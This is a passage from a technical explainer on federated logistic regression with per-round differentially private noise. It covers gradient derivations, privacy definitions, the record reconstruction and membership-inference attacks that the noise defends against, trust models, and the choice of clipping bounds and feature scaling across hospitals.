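# Federated logistic regression with differentially private noise in each round

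## What is being computed, and what does differential privacy promise?

Federated logistic regression lets several institutions fit one statistical model together while each keeps its own records. A typical case is a group of hospitals that want to predict which patients with a disease will suffer a complication. Each hospital has too few of these patients to fit a reliable model alone, and medical data law may prevent the hospitals from combining their records in one database. The *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025) gives both reasons for hospitals' interest in the approach, and cites work on brain tumours where no single location had enough data to train a system.

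In each round, a server that holds no patient records sends the current model to the hospitals. Each hospital computes an update from its own patients' data, and the server averages the updates into a new model. Updates can leak information about patients, so each hospital may add random noise to its update before sending it. Differential privacy is a mathematical definition that quantifies the protection this noise gives.

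McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the term "federated learning" for training on photos and typed text that stay on their owners' phones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) calls this setting "cross-device" and distinguishes it from the "cross-silo" setting, where the participants are organizations such as hospitals or banks. A cross-silo group typically has 2 to 100 members, which are almost always online and can take part in every round. A cross-device network may have up to 10 billion devices. Each device will probably take part only once, and 5% or more of those in a round drop out. The best-known systems in production are cross-device, according to the interview study *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning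 in Practice* (2025), and researchers have paid less attention to the cross-silo setting.

The two settings also differ in who needs protection. A phone usually holds one owner's data, so hiding the phone's contribution hides the person. A hospital's update combines the records of thousands of people, each of whom needs protection. Sites are the institutions in a cross-silo group, which many papers call clients, silos or parties.

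### Logistic regression and its gradient

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome. Each record consists of a feature vector x, with entries such as age and blood pressure, and an outcome y, which is 1 if the complication occurred and 0 if it did not. The model is a vector w of d coefficients. One of them, the intercept, multiplies a constant entry in x. The predicted probability of the complication is

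p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x)),

where w·x is the sum of the features weighted by their coefficients. The log loss measures how badly the prediction missed:

ℓ(w) = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

For a patient who suffered the complication, the loss is 0.11 if the model gave it a 90% chance and 2.30 if the model gave it 10%. Fitting the model means finding the w that minimises the average loss over all records plus an L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖². The penalty keeps the coefficients small, which limits overfitting. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009) treats the same problem, with outcomes coded −1 and +1.

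The usual way to find the minimum is gradient descent: compute the gradient, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and take a small step the other way. For one record the gradient is

∇ℓ(w) = (p − y) x.

By the chain rule, the gradient of one patient's loss with respect to w is the product of two derivatives. The derivative of the loss with respect to p is (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), and the derivative of p with respect to w is p(1 − p)x. The factor p(1 − p) cancels, leaving (p − y)x, so each patient contributes to the gradient in proportion to the error in that patient's prediction.

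Differentiating once more gives p(1 − p)xxᵀ, a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The loss is therefore convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. The penalty adds curvature λ in every direction, so exactly one w minimizes the penalized loss.

The gradient of a single record, (p − y)x, is also short. Since p lies strictly between 0 and 1, p − y is always smaller than 1 in size, so the gradient is never longer than x. If every feature vector has length at most 1, as Chaudhuri and colleagues assume, then no patient's gradient is longer than 1, whatever the current coefficients. The constant entry for the intercept counts towards this length, so a site that scales its medical features to length 1 and then appends a constant 1 ends up with vectors of length √2 and must divide them by √2 to restore the bound. The bound limits in advance how far one patient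 can move a site's update, which determines how much noise the site needs.

### Averaging gradients costs no accuracy

Suppose site k holds n_k records and computes g_k, the average gradient of those records at the current model. With M records across all N sites, the server forms the weighted average

(n_1/M) g_1 + … + (n_N/M) g_N.

Multiplying g_k by n_k turns the average back into a sum over that site's patients. Adding these sums and dividing by M gives the average gradient over all M records, which is what centralised training computes on the pooled data. The gradient of the penalty, λw, does not depend on the records, so the server can add it without the sites' help. If both procedures start from the same coefficients and use the same step size, they produce the same model after every round, apart from rounding error. Without added noise, this form of federation is therefore as accurate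 as centralised training, however much the hospitals' patients differ.

Without the weights, the average can differ from the pooled gradient. If one hospital has 200 records and an average gradient of 0.10 for some coefficient, and another has 800 records and an average of 0.05, the weighted average is 0.06, which equals the pooled value. A plain average gives 0.075, because it counts each patient at the small hospital four times as much as a patient at the large one. When all sites hold the same number of records n, the two averages are equal.

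The argument also holds only if every site records the same features on the same scale, for different patients. The European Union's paper calls this the horizontal case. If one institution held laboratory results and another held prescriptions for the same people (the vertical case), neither could compute p alone.

McMahan and colleagues call the exact scheme FederatedSGD and use it as their baseline. They propose federated averaging, in which each site takes several local steps (gradient steps on its own records) before sending its coefficients to the server. The server then averages the coefficients, again weighted by number of records. With a single step on the full local dataset, this is the same as FederatedSGD. Taking more steps reduces communication, which was the scarce resource on phones. McMahan and colleagues report that deep networks needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with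 synchronised gradient descent.

This saving means that the result no longer exactly matches centralised training, because after its first local step a site computes gradients at a model that has already moved towards its own patients. Suppose two hospitals of equal size have complication rates of 10% and 50%, and the model has only an intercept and no penalty. If each hospital trains to convergence, the intercepts are −2.20 and 0. Their average, −1.10, gives a predicted risk of 25%, while the rate in the pooled records is 30%. Averaging gradients instead would have led to 30%. Averaging fully trained models once is the extreme case, and McMahan and colleagues cite results showing that in the worst case the averaged model is no better than a model from a single client.

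### The definition of differential privacy

Even without noise, the server in these schemes sees only averages, but averages can still expose individuals. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of two questions to a medical database: how many people have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it? Both answers cover a large group, but subtracting one from the other reveals whether X has the trait.

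Differential privacy rules this out by requiring randomness in the answer. Let D and D′ be two datasets that agree in all but one record, and let A be a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into an output. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

P[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

The probabilities refer only to the procedure's own random draws. The definition assumes nothing about the data or what an attacker already knows, so it holds even against someone who has every other record. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) introduced the definition with δ = 0 in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a 2006 conference paper. They point out that no deterministic procedure can satisfy it unless it ignores the data. Releasing exact gradients therefore gives no finite ε, however many patients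 a site averages over.

The term δ allows for a small probability of outright failure. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the inequality with ε = 0. If δ were 1/n, such a procedure would on average expose one patient's full record at a site with n records. Dwork and colleagues therefore want δ to be much smaller than 1/n.

Some papers call two datasets neighbours if one can be obtained from the other by replacing a record, as above, and others if it can be obtained by adding or removing one. Replacing a record amounts to one removal and one addition, so a procedure with ε = 1 under the add-or-remove convention guarantees only ε = 2 under replacement. Procedures reported with the same ε may therefore offer different protection. The guarantee also applies to a single record, and a person may have several. If a patient has a record at each of two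 hospitals and each hospital runs a procedure with privacy loss ε, the guarantee for that patient is 2ε.

### Laplace and Gaussian noise

The amount of noise a result needs depends on its sensitivity, the largest change that replacing one record can cause. A count of patients with a complication has a sensitivity of 1. An average of n gradients, each of length at most 1, has a sensitivity of at most 2/n, because the old and new gradients could point in opposite directions.

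The Laplace mechanism adds a random number z to each coordinate of the result. The density of z is proportional to e^(−|z|/b), where b is the sensitivity divided by ε. Replacing a record shifts the centre of this distribution by at most the sensitivity, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε. This proves ε-differential privacy without a δ term. For a count at ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, whether the hospital has 300 patients or 300,000.

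For a vector, the Laplace mechanism measures sensitivity by adding up the absolute changes in all coordinates (the L1 norm). This suits gradients badly. A vector of ordinary length 1 with 100 coordinates can have absolute values that add up to 10, and the noise on every coordinate grows to match. The Gaussian mechanism instead draws the noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and uses the ordinary (L2) length, so its σ does not grow with the number of coefficients. The price is a δ above zero. For sensitivity Δ, the classical rule is

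σ = Δ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ this comes to 9.7 times the sensitivity. The proof of the rule covers only ε below 1, and Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, show that it cannot extend to all larger values: for large enough ε it sets too little noise. They replace it with a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for every ε,

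Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A computer finds the smallest σ that satisfies it. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the answer is about 3.7 times the sensitivity. In their experiments the exact condition removed at least a third of the noise variance that the classical rule demands, at no cost in privacy.

Once noise has been added to the updates, the privacy guarantee holds under any further computation that does not use the records again. This property, called post-processing, makes differential privacy practical for federated training. The server can average the noisy updates, take a step, round the coefficients or publish the model without weakening the guarantee, and an attacker cannot weaken it by analysing the result, whatever their computing power. In the next round, however, the sites compute on their records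 again, and the privacy losses add up.

### What ε = 1 permits

At ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7. Ignoring δ, an output that has a 10% probability with one version of a patient's record can have a probability of up to 27% with another. Dwork and colleagues also describe the guarantee as a limit on statistical tests. Suppose an attacker uses the output to test whether a patient's record shows a heart condition, and accepts a 5% false alarm rate. At ε = 1, the attacker will detect a real condition at most 13.6% of the time. At ε = 5, that limit rises above 99%, so the guarantee alone rules out very little.

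These are worst-case limits, and an actual attacker may do much less well. They only limit probabilities, so they are weaker than some claims made for differential privacy. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that re-identifying anyone in a database will be impossible. It published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* in March 2025 partly to help buyers think about such claims. No theorem determines the right ε. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, calls the choice "a social question", complicated by the many databases and analyses that include one person's data over a lifetime.

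The definition also does not protect people from what a study finds. Dwork's example is Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. They rise whether or not her record was in the study, and differential privacy limits only the harm from taking part. Dwork adds that the finding may also help Mary, who joins a programme to stop smoking, and that such conclusions are the purpose of medical research. Similarly, an insurer who obtains the hospitals' risk model can apply its coefficient for smoking to any smoker, including people whom none of the hospitals has treated.

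## What do a site's updates reveal, and from whom are records protected?

A site's update can contain a patient's complete record. Suppose a hospital computes a gradient from a single patient. Each coordinate is the prediction error p − y multiplied by one of the patient's features, and the coordinate for the intercept is p − y alone, because the intercept multiplies a constant 1. Dividing any other coordinate by the intercept's gives

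(p − y) x_j / (p − y) = x_j,

which is the feature itself. The server can do this for age, blood pressure and every other entry. It also learns the outcome, since p − y is negative if the patient suffered the complication and positive otherwise.

If a site sends new coefficients after one local step instead of a gradient, a server that knows the step size can still recover the gradient, because the step changes the coefficients by the gradient times the step size, as Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues explain in *Differential Privacy* (2025). If the gradient includes the penalty term λw, the server can subtract it because it knows λ and w.

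### One patient among thousands

With n patients, the same division returns a mix of all their records,

Σ (p_i − y_i) x_i / Σ (p_i − y_i).

The errors for patients with and without the complication have opposite signs, so some weights in this mix are negative and the result may not resemble any real patient. Averaging gives most patients at a large hospital this much protection, but it doesn't protect a patient with an unusual feature.

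Suppose one feature is a diagnosis code that equals 1 for a single patient and 0 for everyone else. The other patients contribute nothing to that coordinate of the site's average gradient, so it equals (p − y)/n, and its sign reveals the patient's outcome. If the hospital has 1,000 patients and training starts with all coefficients at zero, every p is 0.5, so the coordinate is −0.0005 if this patient had the complication and +0.0005 if not. The attacker must know from elsewhere that only one patient has the code. If two patients have it, an attacker who knows one of their records can subtract that patient's contribution and infer the other's outcome in the same way.

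The server can learn more about the patient with each round. Once it knows y, the same coordinate gives the patient's predicted risk p in each round, and therefore w·x, which provides one linear equation in the patient's remaining features. After enough rounds with sufficiently different coefficients, the server can solve for the whole record. In honest training, the coefficients change less and less, so later equations add little information.

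### How far reconstruction has got

For models without such a simple formula, attackers can search for the record. They start from a random guess, compute the gradient it would produce, and adjust the guess until its gradient matches the one the site sent. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues describe this procedure, which works best when the gradient is computed from few records.

Closed-form attacks on neural networks have advanced quickly. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) reports that earlier single-round attacks recovered only about half of a batch of 100 records, even when the attacker controlled the network's parameters. The paper's own attack recovers 94 to 100% of batches of up to 128 photographs while only observing an honestly trained network. However, a site sends far more numbers per round when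 training these networks than when fitting a logistic regression. A site that fits 30 coefficients sends 30 numbers, however many patients it has, and an honest server is very unlikely to be able to separate thousands of records from them. Some exact passive attacks also need batches with fewer records than features, which is rare in tables of patients or customers.

A dishonest server can do much better. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) attacked a site that trained a three-layer network on 2,048 records from US census income data and used all of them in every update. Each of the 1,000 first-layer neurons responds only to records on one side of a threshold chosen by the server. Subtracting the gradients of two neighbouring neurons leaves only the contribution of the records between their thresholds. If only one record lies there, a division like the one above recovers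 it. The attack recovered all 2,048 records exactly in 11 rounds, and the attacker could identify the correct reconstructions with an algebraic test.

Logistic regression has no such neurons, but the server can imitate a threshold by sending very large coefficients. It can choose them so that p is almost 1 for patients over 100 years old and almost 0 for everyone else. In the next round it moves the threshold beyond the oldest patient, so that p is almost 0 for all. The site's gradient is

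(1/n) Σ p_i x_i − (1/n) Σ y_i x_i,

and the second sum doesn't depend on the coefficients. It cancels when the server subtracts one round from the other, which leaves the feature vectors of the patients over 100, added up and divided by n. The intercept coordinate shows how many there are. If there is one, the server has that patient's features after two rounds.

Extracting every record this way would take at least as many rounds as there are records, because each round tests only one threshold. A site could also refuse absurd coefficients, although Diana and colleagues assume that sites accept any they receive. Noise is the more dependable defence, because the limit on one patient's gradient holds for any coefficients.

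Some studies report that reconstruction fails. In *Federated Learning for Multi-Center Sepsis Early Prediction with Privacy-Preserving*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on 648 surgical patients from three Chinese hospitals and concluded that an attacker could not recover patient data even without noise. Their evidence is a mean error of 0.226, but this error compares predicted sepsis probabilities with the patients' true outcomes, so it doesn't measure whether an attacker could recover age or laboratory results. The figure isn't reassuring about outcomes either, because an attacker who gave every patient a probability of 50% would have a higher error, 0.5.

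### Finding out who took part

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a certain person's record was in the training data. If the model was trained on cancer patients, learning that the record was included reveals the person's cancer diagnosis. Membership inference can work when reconstruction doesn't, because the attacker already has the person's record and only has to test whether it was used in training.

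For a released average a, the attacker needs the candidate's record x and the population average μ, and computes the score

(a − μ)·(x − μ).

A member's own record pulls the average slightly towards x, which raises the score. If the d features are independent with variance 1, members score d/n on average and non-members score 0, and both scores have a standard deviation of about √(d/n). The gap between members and non-members is therefore √(d/n) standard deviations. With 30 features and 10,000 patients, the gap is 0.05 standard deviations, and the attacker would rank a member above a non-member only about 51.5% of the time. With 20,000 gene measurements on 500 patients, the gap is 6.3 standard deviations, and the attacker would almost never be wrong. A gradient is also an average over patients, so the same kind of test applies to it.

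*A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) analyses this score for averages that contain error. If there are enough features and the error is about α per coordinate, the attacker can identify on the order of 1/α² members, or on the order of 100 people when the error is 0.1. No test can guarantee more, because a mechanism that averaged only 1/α² randomly chosen records would be just as accurate.

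Experiments show the same dependence on the number of features. *FPLIER* (2026) presents a federated method for finding patterns in gene activity and tests it with membership attacks during training and after release. The training-time attack had an AUROC close to 1 when there were few records relative to genes. AUROC is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC fell sharply as the number of records approached the number of genes. Adding public data or reducing the number of features therefore lowered the risk considerably.

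Attackers who interfere with training again do better than those who only observe it. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) compares attacks that guess whether a record was used in training, using Texas100, a benchmark built from hospital discharge records. With ordinary federated averaging and similar data at each client, a passive attack was right for 64% of the records tested, while four active attacks were right for 78 to 90%.

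Records can still be at risk when one attack performs poorly. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) proves that an attacker sometimes needs many more reference records than the model had training records. Current attacks cannot benefit from that many, so they may understate the risk when an attacker can easily get data about the population.

### Why hiding the updates isn't enough

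Cryptography can hide individual updates from the server, but it doesn't change the finished model. Pustozerova, Baumbach and Mayer (2023) point out in *Analysing Utility Loss in Federated Learning with Differential Privacy* that anyone who receives that model can still attack it.

Logistic regression gives an exact example. At the minimum of the penalised loss, the gradients of all records and the penalty add up to zero:

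(p − y) x + Σ_others (p_i − y_i) x_i + nλw = 0.

An attacker who has the coefficients and every record except one can compute the last two terms, which leaves (p − y)x for the missing patient. Dividing by the intercept coordinate gives the features, as before. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, prove this for a broad family of models that includes linear and logistic regression. They note that the attack works whether or not the model overfits. It does need coefficients from a fit that has reached the exact minimum. They consider an attacker with all the other records unrealistic, but study this case because a defence that works against such an attacker also works against weaker ones. Differential privacy allows for the same attacker.

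Realistic attackers can also succeed, though mostly against a minority of patients. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, tested seven medical datasets. For one of them, a table of 418,007 emergency department records with 64 features, they trained networks to predict hospital admission. For each dataset they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, and measured how well an attacker could tell from a record's predicted probability whether the model had trained on that record. The attacks did little better than guessing on average, but were highly successful against a small group of patients in every dataset.

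In the emergency data, the share of patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, was more than twice as high among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset. Some patients remained exposed even if the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, complaints and vital signs.

The attack uses only the finished model's predictions, so Knolle and colleagues say that federated learning provides no protection against it. The networks in this test had about 1.5 million parameters, and larger ones exposed more patients. A logistic regression with a few dozen coefficients probably exposes fewer, but the experiments don't show how many fewer.

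### Who is trusted

Differential privacy limits all these attacks, but only when the attacker sees nothing except the protected output. If the server adds the noise, it has already seen the exact updates. Papers therefore need to state where the noise is added and whose data it protects. The table follows the classification in Lowy and Razaviyayn's (2021) *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* and adds the usual source of the noise.

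| Trust model | Protected unit | Whom a patient must trust | Who adds the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local privacy | One person's data | Nobody | The patient, before the hospital sees the data |
| Record-level privacy at each site | One record | The patient's own hospital | Each hospital |
| Trusted shuffler | One record | The patient's own hospital and the shuffler | Each hospital |
| Central privacy | One record | All hospitals and the server | Usually the server |
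| Institution-level privacy | A hospital's whole dataset | All hospitals and the server | Usually the server |

Local privacy is poorly suited to hospitals, which need patients' true test results to treat them. Central privacy requires patients to trust organisations they may never have heard of. A shuffler is an intermediate option that mixes up the sites' messages so that the server cannot tell which site sent each one. Mixing alone provides no differential privacy, so the messages must already contain some noise.

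Lowy and Razaviyayn argue that record-level privacy at each site fits how people already behave, since patients trust their own hospital with their records but not necessarily the server or the other hospitals. The formal name is inter-silo record-level differential privacy (ISRL-DP). Let M(X) be the full transcript of the messages that all sites send during training on the combined data X. The training procedure is (ε, δ)-ISRL-DP if M satisfies the (ε, δ)-differential privacy inequality for any two datasets that differ in one record at one site.

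This definition is demanding because it applies to the whole transcript, which includes the messages from every round. A site that uses ε = 1 in each of 50 rounds therefore cannot report ε = 1 for the whole run. The transcript also includes messages other than gradients, so the guarantee fails if a hospital sends exact feature means so that all sites can scale their data alike, or reports its exact validation accuracy after each round.

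The differential privacy guarantee holds even if the server and all the other hospitals work together against one patient. It also covers every model the server sends out, including the last, because post-processing can't weaken differential privacy. Each hospital can choose its own ε.

### Protecting the hospital or the patient

Several recent medical papers protect the institution instead. *Fed-IGTD* (2026) converts tabular records to images and trains a network at five clients. Each client clips its whole update to a fixed length, and the server adds noise scaled to that length. *Recovering Clinical Utility Under Differential Privacy* (Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida, 2026) uses a similar scheme for five heart disease datasets with 123 to 4,238 records, but each hospital adds the noise before sending its update.

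This choice lets a site train in any way it likes, without clipping each patient's gradient, because the clipping length alone determines the sensitivity. The guarantee covers all of a patient's records at one hospital, however many there are. It can also hide facts about the institution, such as a hospital's complication rate or a bank's share of bad loans. Record-level noise leaves these facts almost fully visible, since one record in 10,000 hardly changes them. Tertulino and colleagues call their approach a pragmatic balance and say that record-level noise would reduce accuracy substantially more.

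In principle, an institution-level guarantee also protects each patient from anyone who sees only the protected output, because replacing one record is a special case of replacing a hospital's whole dataset. If the guarantee covers only a hospital's joining or leaving, ε doubles. A useful ε is hard to reach with so few hospitals.

Suppose each of N sites clips its update to length at most C, and the server averages the updates. One site can move the average by about C/N. Noise with this standard deviation on each of 30 coefficients has a typical length of 5.5C/N. With five hospitals, the noise has length 1.1C, which is longer than any average the hospitals could produce. With 10,000 phones, it has length 0.0005C. Institution-level privacy therefore works well on phones. Hospitals are few but have many patients, and only record-level privacy takes advantage of the number of patients.

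Tertulino and colleagues state an ε of about 4.2 for 100 rounds with noise of standard deviation 0.8C. This looks far too low if every hospital takes part in every round, because 100 rounds with this noise protect a hospital only as well as a single release with a tenth of the noise. Under Balle and Wang's exact condition with δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is then about 130 for the updates that one hospital sends, and would be about 39 for someone who sees only the averaged models if all five hospitals had equal weight. Neither value usefully limits an attacker. The researchers add that patients' privacy rests mainly on records never leaving the hospital, but the algebra above shows that this is weak protection.

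Tertulino (2025), the lead author of that study, had reached a different conclusion in *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction*. The benchmark divides 466,351 hospital admissions among five care units. It puts ε for institution-level noise between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and says ε would be unusably large at any noise level. This is overstated, because enough noise can bring ε down to any value, but the model would be worthless long before ε reached 1. When noise was added to each record's gradient instead, ε for the same five units was between 1.19 and 9.12 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and was lowest for the emergency department, by far the largest unit.

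In *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, Nayak (2024) simulates 20 banks and hospitals with institution-level noise, and warns that an attacker with access to intermediate models might still infer facts about individual records. For especially sensitive data, Nayak suggests also adding record-level noise during each client's local training.

For hospitals and banks, record-level privacy at each site is the better default, but one person may have several records. Knolle and colleagues found that at a record-level ε of 1, attacks on some patients with several records were more successful than the guarantee allows for a single record. They propose treating all of a patient's records as one protected unit. A hospital can do this for its own patients by clipping each patient's combined contribution, but it cannot see those patients' records at other sites.

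## What happens in one round of noisy training?

To protect individual records, each hospital modifies ordinary federated gradient descent by limiting how much any one record can contribute to its gradient and adding noise to the result before sending it.

Suppose five hospitals, each with 2,000 records, fit a model with 21 coefficients: an intercept and 20 medical features. Every feature vector, including the constant entry for the intercept, has length at most 1. The hospitals plan 50 rounds, use all their records in each round, and allow a privacy budget of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for the whole run. Before the first round they agree on a clipping bound C = 1, a noise level σ = 0.0264, a step size η and a penalty λ, and they choose these values without looking at the records. Each round then has eight steps:

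1. The server sends the current coefficients w to all five hospitals.
2. Each hospital computes the gradient of every one of its records, g_i = (p_i − y_i) x_i. Only the hospital sees these.
3. The hospital clips them: it multiplies any gradient longer than C by C/‖g_i‖, which shortens it to length C and keeps its direction. Only the hospital knows which gradients it shortened.
4. The hospital averages the clipped gradients. This average is still exact, so it must not leave the building.
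5. The hospital draws 21 random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and adds one to each coordinate.
6. The hospital sends the noisy average. The server sees it and knows which hospital sent it.
7. The server averages the five updates, weighting each by the hospital's number of records.
8. The server adds the gradient of the penalty and takes a step, w_new = w − η(g̃ + λw), where g̃ is the average from step 7. All the hospitals see w_new when the next round begins.

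A hospital never receives another hospital's update, but it knows η and λ, so it can compute g̃ from two successive models and subtract its own contribution to get the sum of the other four hospitals' contributions. *PAC-DP* (2026) describes a similar view for the server, which sees the noisy uploads, the shared model and the list of participating sites, but no records, single-record gradients or unclipped values. The paper's guarantee does not cover whether a site took part in a round.

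The noise in step 5 must be new each round. If a hospital added the same 21 numbers in two rounds, the server could subtract one update from the other and the noise would cancel.

Drawing the noise takes almost no computing time. Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine (2026), in *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation*, timed a similar procedure and found that clipping took 92% of each client's computation, while drawing the noise took a quarter of a millisecond. In logistic regression, clipping is also quick, because the length of a record's gradient is |p_i − y_i| times the length of x_i, and the hospital needs to compute the length of x_i only once.

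Lowy and Razaviyayn analyse a version in which each site uses a random sample of its records in every round. Their procedure returns a weighted average of the models from all rounds rather than only the final model, which averages out some of the noise.

### How far one record can move the average

Suppose a hospital replaces one patient's record. The other 1,999 gradients stay the same, because the hospital computes all of them at the w it received. (That w may itself depend on the old record through earlier rounds, but the privacy loss of those rounds already covers this.) At worst the old and new clipped gradients have length C and point in opposite directions, so the average changes by at most

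2C/n = 2 × 1/2,000 = 0.001.

*DP-FedSOFIM* (2026) derives the same bound for a site's clipped gradient. *Distributed Learning without Distress* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gives the bound for a plain average over all sites, which is the single-site bound divided by the number of sites. This smaller bound applies only if nobody sees the separate updates.

If neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record, the sum of the clipped gradients changes by at most C. If a hospital divides this sum by a fixed, public number n, the sensitivity is C/n, or 0.0005, and the hospital needs half the noise for the same stated ε. As explained earlier, that ε is a weaker guarantee. The hospital also loses this reduction in noise if it divides by its actual number of records, since removing a patient then changes the divisor as well. The average changes by (a − m)/n, where a is the removed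 gradient and m is the average of the rest, and this can again reach 2C/n. When neighbouring datasets differ in size, the number of records is also private information, so a hospital can't simply send it to the server for use as a weight.

With replacement, σ = 0.0264 is 26.4 times the sensitivity, the ratio needed to spread ε = 1 over 50 rounds. Averaging five independent noise terms divides their standard deviation by √5, so the noise in the step 7 gradient has a standard deviation of 0.0118 per coordinate. The noise vector has 21 coordinates and a typical length of 0.054.

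### Noise and signal

Whether noise of 0.0118 is large depends on the coefficient and the stage of training. Suppose 30% of patients suffer the complication and training starts with all coefficients at zero, so every p is 0.5. If the constant entry is 0.71, the intercept coordinate of the average gradient is (0.5 − 0.3) × 0.71 = 0.14, twelve times the noise.

The signal is weaker relative to the noise for the medical features. They share the remaining length, so if they are centred on zero and vary equally, each has a standard deviation of at most 0.16. For a feature whose correlation with the outcome is 0.2, the gradient coordinate is about 0.2 × 0.46 × 0.16 = 0.015, where 0.46 is the standard deviation of the outcome. This is barely larger than the noise in the average and smaller than the noise in any one hospital's update.

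Training can still find the coefficient because the signal points the same way in successive rounds, while the noise varies randomly. Over 50 rounds, a steady signal would add up to 50 times its size in one round, but the noise adds up to only about seven times its one-round size.

But the signal shrinks as training proceeds. At the minimum of the penalised loss, the average gradient and the penalty cancel exactly, so late updates are almost entirely noise. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) shows the updates getting shorter in training both with and without noise.

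Gradients are larger in early rounds, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Wei and colleagues suggest spending more of the privacy budget in early rounds, which means less noise early and more later. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* considers schedules that reduce the noise as training goes on. For logistic regression with a penalty, the second idea looks better. Noise distorts large early gradients less, and later steps partly correct the errors it causes. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) proves that, for losses of this kind, each further gradient step shrinks the effect of earlier noise by a constant factor. Noise from the last round stays in the final model in full because no later step shrinks it.

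### Choosing the clipping bound

In the five-hospital example, clipping has no effect because no gradient is longer than its feature vector and no feature vector is longer than 1. It only guards against incorrectly scaled records. A smaller C would reduce the noise in proportion but introduce bias.

Clipping biases the model by shrinking the gradients of the patients it predicts worst. In a model with only an intercept (x = 1 for everyone) and a complication rate of 10%, the fitted probability without clipping is 10%. With a clipping bound of C = 0.5, a patient who had the complication contributes −0.5 to the gradient instead of −0.9, while each other patient still contributes the predicted probability p. The average gradient is zero when 0.9p = 0.1 × 0.5, so the model predicts a risk of 5.6%. A low clipping bound therefore makes a model underestimate the risk of a rare outcome. More records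 would reduce the noise but not this error.

The hospitals can reduce the noise without adding bias or weakening privacy while w is short. When feature vectors have length at most 1, the prediction error |p − y| can't exceed 1/(1 + e^(−‖w‖)). At w = 0 this limit is 0.5, so the hospitals could halve both C and the noise in the first round without shortening any gradient. They all know w, so they can compute the limit without using their records. The benefit shrinks quickly as w grows, since the limit is already 0.95 when w has length 3.

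Many papers instead adapt the clipping bound to the gradients. The review *Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which clipping to the median length of the updates worked well across a range of tasks. *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026) adjusts the bound during training and scales the noise with it.

In logistic regression, lowering the clipping bound as the average gradient shrinks is risky because it will clip more and more patients. The average shrinks during training because the gradients of different patients cancel, but individual gradients can stay large. For example, a patient with a predicted risk of 30% still contributes an error of 0.3 or −0.7 at the end of training.

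The other reason is privacy. The median gradient length is computed from patients' records, so a hospital that uses it must add noise to it and count it against the privacy budget. Wei and colleagues set their bound to the median length of the unclipped gradients across training but do not include this in their privacy analysis. Bounds that differ between sites would give the server still more information, and *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) rejects them because they would reveal the size of each site's gradients.

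### Scaling the features

The same reasoning applies to the features. Age in years and a laboratory value in milligrams need a common scale, and the usual method is to divide each feature by its largest value or its standard deviation in the data. This invalidates the sensitivity calculation, because changing one record can change the scaled values of all the others. Suppose a hospital divides every length of stay by the longest, 200 days. If it replaces that patient's record with one of 100 days, and 100 is then the longest stay, every other patient's scaled value doubles. All 2,000 gradients change, so the average can move by much more than 0.001, even though the hospital clips each gradient correctly.

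Limits from outside the data avoid the problem. The hospitals could agree to cap length of stay at 60 days and systolic blood pressure at 250 mmHg, and to divide by those numbers. *Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (2026) likewise restricts every covariate and outcome to a range fixed in advance, because sensitivity would otherwise be unbounded. After dividing, a hospital can shrink any feature vector still longer than 1. This step uses only the patient's own record, so it needs no noise. If no public range exists, the hospital can estimate one with noise, which uses part of the privacy budget.

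Setting a feature's limit too high also shrinks its gradient coordinate relative to the noise. If the agreed limit for length of stay were 1,000 days, almost all scaled values would be close to zero, and so would the matching gradient coordinates, but the noise would still be 0.0118.

### Sending coefficients instead of gradients

In many federated systems, each client takes several local steps and then sends its coefficients or the change in them. The two common ways to add noise protect different units.

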